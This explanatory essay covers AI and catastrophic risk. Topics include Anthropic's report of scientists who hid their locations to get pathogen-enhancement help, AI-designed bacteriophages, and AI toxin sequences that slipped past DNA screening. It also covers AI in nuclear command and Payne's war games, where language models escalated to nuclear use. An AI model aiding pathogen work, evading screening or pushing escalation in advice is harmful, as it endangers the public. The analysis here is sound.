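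On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a threat report with evidence about real users. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), the users hid which countries they were in while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic blocked them.

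Hiding a location does not by itself show bad intent, because Anthropic does not offer Claude everywhere and people in excluded countries often disguise where they are just to use it. Scientists also sometimes make pathogens more dangerous to study them, though this practice is controversial. The five cases do not provide a measure of uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude or how many similar users Anthropic missed.

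Even so, the people in these cases were trained and went to a general chatbot for help, so the usual view of chatbots as a danger only in the hands of amateurs is wrong. A scientist can check a chatbot's answers and already has much of the practical skill that a novice lacks. Experiments that measure how much chatbots help novices, such as RAND's, would not detect this kind of help.

Gounder, a physician who describes herself as "very, very worried," also points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily. No law required it to look for such users or block them.

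### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The danger of novices using chatbots to make weapons depends largely on how much tacit knowledge a weapon requires. If it requires a lot, a novice with perfect instructions will probably still fail.

In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea. They point to people who carried out difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also argue that scientists can put much of their supposedly tacit knowledge into words, and have done so in detailed accounts of how to construct viruses. They questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through difficult virus work.

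The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at chemistry, but living organisms are less predictable than chemicals, and mistakes with them are harder to see. Brent and McKelvey judged the three models' guidance accurate, but no novice tried to follow it in a laboratory.

People who think tacit knowledge is still the main obstacle cite the history of weapons programs. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even the Soviet Union, with thousands of scientists and ample funding, struggled to move production from one site to another. Experienced staff had to go along and adapt the written protocols, which were not enough on their own. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known injuries.

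This history is good evidence that documents are a poor substitute for experience, but its implications for chatbots are less clear. Unlike a written protocol, a chatbot can answer questions. It can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which is the ability that the Virology Capabilities Test measures. The disagreement is about how much of a skilled colleague's help a chatbot can provide.

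An experiment can test that directly by giving novices a series of harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills, letting half of them use a chatbot and limiting the rest to the internet. If the chatbot group completed the whole series several times as often as the other group, Brent and McKelvey would be largely right. The historians would be largely right if the chatbot group received correct advice and still failed at the same manual steps as the other group.

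Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a trial much like this in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

That slightly favors the historians, at least for the models of mid-2025. The percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a real benefit. The participants also had only weeks, whereas a committed group could practice for years. A larger trial with current models would be better evidence than even a large number of alarming transcripts.

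### AI-designed viruses

Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle for users of biological design tools, because many already work in laboratories. In August 2026, *Science* published the clearest demonstration so far of what these tools can do. A team including Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, used AI to design complete viruses. Hie told Riddle that the lab broke into applause when the team presented the results.

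The model had learned patterns in natural DNA, much as a language model learns patterns in text, and it used them to write new viral genomes. The team made the DNA and put it into bacteria, which then produced viruses unknown in nature that could infect other bacteria. Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist at the University of Manchester who was not involved, called the work "an important milestone" in an article by Zimmer (2026). The new viruses cannot harm people, since they all resemble a natural virus that infects only bacteria. When the team first released the work in September 2025, it reported 16 working viruses from about 300 designs, so it still needed laboratory tests to identify them.

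These viruses are a long way from one that could cause a pandemic. Viruses that infect people generally have to get past the immune system and spread from person to person, and this experiment tested neither ability. As a precaution, the Stanford researchers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the model's training data.

Nobody knows how much protection that gives. Allison Berke, a senior engineer at RAND, told Scientific American that it is unclear how a model's training data affects what the model can do. A model might need data on a particular family of viruses to recreate a dangerous member of it, or a more general collection of viral genomes might be enough, which would be much harder to guard against. Baker told Brumfiel in 2023 that protein design relied on decades of work and a database with few equals in science. If viral design depends as heavily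 on specialized data, controlling access to that data could slow misuse considerably.

As another safeguard, DNA companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft found that some AI-generated toxin sequences got through, and developers patched the screening software, which reduced the problem. Viral genomes are more complex than those sequences, so it is still unclear whether screening would catch an AI-designed virus.

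Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for several layers of defense now, before AI-enabled weapons are shown to work. The case for this does not depend on who is right about tacit knowledge, because screening DNA orders makes an attack harder for both an expert with a design tool and a novice with a chatbot. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe how hard it is for regulators to write rules for AI systems whose behavior they cannot fully predict.

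## What has he reported on nuclear risk, and where does AI come in?

Brumfiel has reported on nuclear risk for years, mostly without mentioning AI. Three of his stories since 2022 cover an attack on a Ukrainian power plant, a Russian anti-satellite weapon and a secret rewrite of American reactor rules. AI comes up only in the last, because technology companies want the reactors' electricity. The evidence on AI and the control of nuclear weapons comes from other people.

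### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, on the night of March 3, 2022, as its security camera footage streamed on YouTube. Brumfiel, Rizzo and colleagues reviewed all four hours and 21 minutes of the footage for *Video analysis reveals Russian attack on Ukrainian nuclear plant veered near disaster* (2022). They compared it with photographs and video from the plant's operator. Leone Hadavi, an open-source analyst at the Centre for Information Resilience, helped them interpret the fighting.

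About ten armored vehicles and two tanks approached the plant. After a Ukrainian missile disabled one tank, the two sides fought for about two hours, and Russian troops repeatedly fired heavy weapons toward the reactor buildings. The footage supported the Ukrainian regulator's reports of damage to the Unit 1 reactor building, the Unit 6 transformer and the spent fuel storage area. Another video showed what might have been a Russian shell less than 250 feet from the Unit 2 reactor building, though Hadavi could not identify it with confidence.

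All this went well beyond the first account from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose director had mentioned a single projectile hitting a training building. NPR could not tell whether the troops meant to hit sensitive parts of the plant or were returning fire from Ukrainians who were off camera.

The headline's "near disaster" is harder to support. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said thick containment protects the reactors, but the cooling pipes, backup generators and electrical yards they depend on are exposed. If the fighting had destroyed more of this equipment and engineers had been unable to reach the backups, core damage could have started within a couple of hours, as at Fukushima. Tom Bielefeld, a nuclear security analyst, spoke of "a near miss," but he was referring to a less protected building for radioactive waste, where a hit might have caused a local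 release.

In *Take a Deep Breath*, Franovich called the comparison with Fukushima flawed and gratuitous. Franovich had been an inspector for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American commercial reactors, and served on its Fukushima response team. Only one Zaporizhzhia reactor was running, at about 60% power. The plant still had outside electricity, and its undamaged diesel generators could have cooled the fuel for at least seven days. Franovich also agreed with the agency's director that the attack did not affect the safety systems.

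The two sides mostly agree about the damage. Lyman's warning was conditional, and Franovich shows that several more things would have had to go wrong. But the safety systems' survival doesn't show that firing toward them was a small risk. The footage is strong evidence that the attack was reckless, but only weak evidence of how close the plant came to a meltdown. Judging that takes an engineering estimate, which the story doesn't include.

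### A Russian weapon against satellites

In February 2024, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee publicly urged President Biden to declassify information about an unnamed security threat. An official told NPR that the threat involved a Russian nuclear system in space that could target satellites, which ABC News, *The Washington Post* and others had already reported. Brumfiel (2024) wrote in *Russia is developing nuclear capability to threaten satellites, source says* that it was unclear whether the system was a bomb or a nuclear-powered device.

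Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, an expert on space weapons, explained that a nuclear bomb makes no destructive shock wave in a vacuum. Its radiation can still ruin satellites. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon high above the Pacific, and the radiation it left in orbit damaged many satellites over the following weeks. A bomb might work against Starlink, the network of thousands of satellites that Ukraine's army uses, but it would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites. Weeden thought a reactor was more likely, perhaps one that powers a jammer.

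NPR's *Russia is working on a weapon to destroy satellites* (2024) reported that John Kirby, a White House spokesman, had confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon and had not deployed it. Kirby would not describe the weapon further, and the public evidence that it was nuclear still came from an unnamed official.

On the radio that day, Brumfiel (2024) went further and concluded that the system was likely some sort of nuclear power source. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had told him that nobody could maintain a bomb in orbit, but said he was only "somewhat skeptical" that the system was one. Brumfiel also noted that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and that Kirby had said the system could not attack people on Earth.

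The conclusion soon looked wrong. According to the Arms Control Association, CNN reported the next day that officials familiar with the intelligence said the system involved a nuclear explosive. The Federation of American Scientists inferred the same from Kirby's public remark that deploying the system would violate the treaty, since nuclear weapons are the main thing the treaty specifically bans from space. Brumfiel had treated the ban as a reason to doubt that Russia was building a bomb. His written story, which left the question open, now looks more accurate.

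### The rewritten reactor rules

Brumfiel had much better evidence for his January 2026 story. Brumfiel (2026), *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, is based on more than a dozen unpublished Department of Energy orders that he obtained. President Trump had told the department to approve at least three experimental reactors and have them running by July 4, 2026. The department regulates its own reactors partly through internal orders, which it can change without public comment. It rewrote these orders and shared them with the companies building the reactors, but not with the public.

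NPR compared the old and new texts and found that more than 750 pages had been cut, leaving about a third of the original length. Seven security directives totaling over 500 pages had become one 23-page order. A shorter rule can be just as strict, so the changes in wording are more informative than the page counts. Under the old rules, groundwater "must be protected" from radioactive contamination, while the new ones, as Brumfiel reported on the radio, require only "consideration" of avoiding or minimizing it. The department also dropped the requirement that a named engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system, and the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit.

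The experts did not object to every change. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office under Biden, thought the rule on doses was worth reconsidering because regulators had often applied it too strictly. She and several others objected more to the secrecy. The department replied that the new rules removed administrative burdens and still required reactors to be safe and secure.

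The documents prove what the department changed and that the public had no say, but not how much more likely an accident has become. That depends on the designs and on the roughly 40 experts reviewing them. Brumfiel also found that each company had a "Concierge Team" whose members report directly to the energy secretary. He raised the possibility that the reviewers could be pressured but had no example of it.

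AI is part of the reason for the hurry. Amazon, Google and Meta back the new reactors, which they hope will one day power AI. Amazon and Google also give money to NPR, as the story disclosed. Days after the story ran, the department exempted the experimental reactors from a major environmental law, as NPR (2026) reported. The department had told NPR only that it would publish the new rules "later this year," and it did so about a month after the story. In a follow-up by Brumfiel (2026), Lyman still worried that the rush threatened safety.

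### From warning sensors to a launch order

The search found no story by Brumfiel on AI in nuclear command and control. The closest item in WNYC's list of his work is from March 1, 2022, and concerns Vladimir Putin's unclear orders to Russia's nuclear forces. Its summary does not mention AI.

A launch order comes at the end of a long process, and Shanahan, a retired American general, describes several places where AI could enter it:

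- Software could help radars and satellites detect an attack and track the other side's forces.
- Computer-vision programs such as Maven could identify objects in images, and language models could summarize intelligence about what the enemy intends.
- Planners could use AI to develop options for a response.
- A decision-support system could present the situation and recommend an option to the president and advisers.
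- A machine could issue or carry out the order itself, which is the step that governments have said they will leave to people.

AI is attractive here because it could save time. If a state plans to launch before incoming missiles land, its leader may have only minutes to decide. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in January 2025 that the American military had so far kept AI out of nuclear command and control, but discussed using it to process intelligence on a possible strike faster and so give the president longer to think. Trevithick (2025) reported in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that by March, Pentagon leaders saw AI in this role as critical to deterrence. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command responsible for nuclear forces, told senators that month that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to people. *Artificial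 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) includes a more routine use, predicting when equipment needs maintenance, among the possible benefits, but calls for meaningful human control over nuclear decisions.

Shanahan mainly argues that a rule about the last step does not protect the earlier ones. Suppose a vision program mistakes a routine movement of missile launchers for preparation to fire. An analyst includes the error in a report, a language model summarizes the report without the analyst's doubts, and planning software produces options for responding to an imminent attack. The president then decides freely, and a human has been in the loop throughout, but the decision is based on false information. Several systems may also seem to confirm one another when they all depend on the same mistake.

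Automation bias makes such errors harder to catch, particularly in a crisis. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are reading, because much of it would come from ordinary intelligence and weapons systems outside the nuclear chain. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others feed into them. An enemy could also plant false evidence, such as a deepfake of a leader announcing an attack. NTI, whose team interviewed 32 experts, is also concerned about unreliable information.

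AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war without any error. If it became good at finding submarines and mobile launchers, a state might fear losing the weapons it relies on to retaliate, and so have a reason to strike first.

Shanahan accepts that better detection could also make false alarms rarer, and in September 2025 knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. The argument about false confidence is therefore a forecast, but a plausible one because it relies on familiar human weaknesses. By the same argument, proposals to save time would help much more if officials used the extra minutes to check a warning against a source that does not share the same software than if they read a more polished version of the same warning. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, which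 would at least make clear what needs checking.

### Payne's war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave when they play the leaders themselves. Payne, a professor at King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a planned action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The program showed the models a description of each option but hid its score. It occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

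The paper reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. It gives the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. At least one side made such signals in every game. News accounts differ on what the 95% refers to. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) put signaling in its headline, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported use.

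The figure for use is probably a ceiling. It counts games that reached a score of 450, the value of a limited nuclear strike. But a threat against major cities scores 850, so a side could pass 450 without firing anything. The rates for individual models, each out of 14 games, were lower:

| Model | Signaling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic war (1,000) |
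|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option that the accident rule escalated to strategic war. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it reached the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it reached the threshold every time and won 75% of its games. A safety test that used only open-ended scenarios would have missed this. But the deadline games also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the plot.

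The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy struck. These incentives make the 95% figure a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real government. They can't fully explain the escalation, though, since GPT-5.2 held back under the same scoring when it had no deadline. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have since replaced all three he tested.

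Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such experiments as war games at all. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie is a war-gaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that people hold war games to learn how humans judge a crisis under pressure, and that expecting to learn this from a model playing another model is a "category error."

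Panda and Reddie also find the escalation unsurprising, because language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and says little about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they discuss their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation is uncertain. They also misdescribe one of Payne's ideas. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 more restrained, not more eager to escalate.

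Their objection is convincing against anyone who uses the results to predict what human leaders would do. It is less convincing as an answer to the worry about AI advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, but militaries already use such models for decision support. If a model has learned a one-sided view of nuclear strategy from its training data, an official who asks it for options may get ones that reflect that view. A better experiment would give an AI adviser to some teams of human players and not to others, then compare how often each group escalated.

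### The hypothetical missile attack

A disputed conversation about a missile attack helped worsen relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic before the ultimatum that Brumfiel and Bond covered. Albergotti (2026) first reported it in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would stop Claude from helping to shoot them down. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

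Anthropic called that "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* gives a defense official's version, in which the missile was intercontinental and the meeting took place in January. In that version, too, Amodei supposedly said that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Nobody has published a recording or notes, and the Pentagon's side comes from unnamed people who disagree on details. Anthropic's claim about the contract would be easier to check, because the drafts would show whether they allowed missile defense.

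The question was about shooting missiles down, not launching them. A senior defense official told *The Washington Post*, in an article the Inquirer carried, that the Pentagon still requires a human in the loop for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative answered that the real issue was how much AI would influence that person, which is also Shanahan's point.

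Courts have split over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. As of mid-November, the ruling against the company stood.
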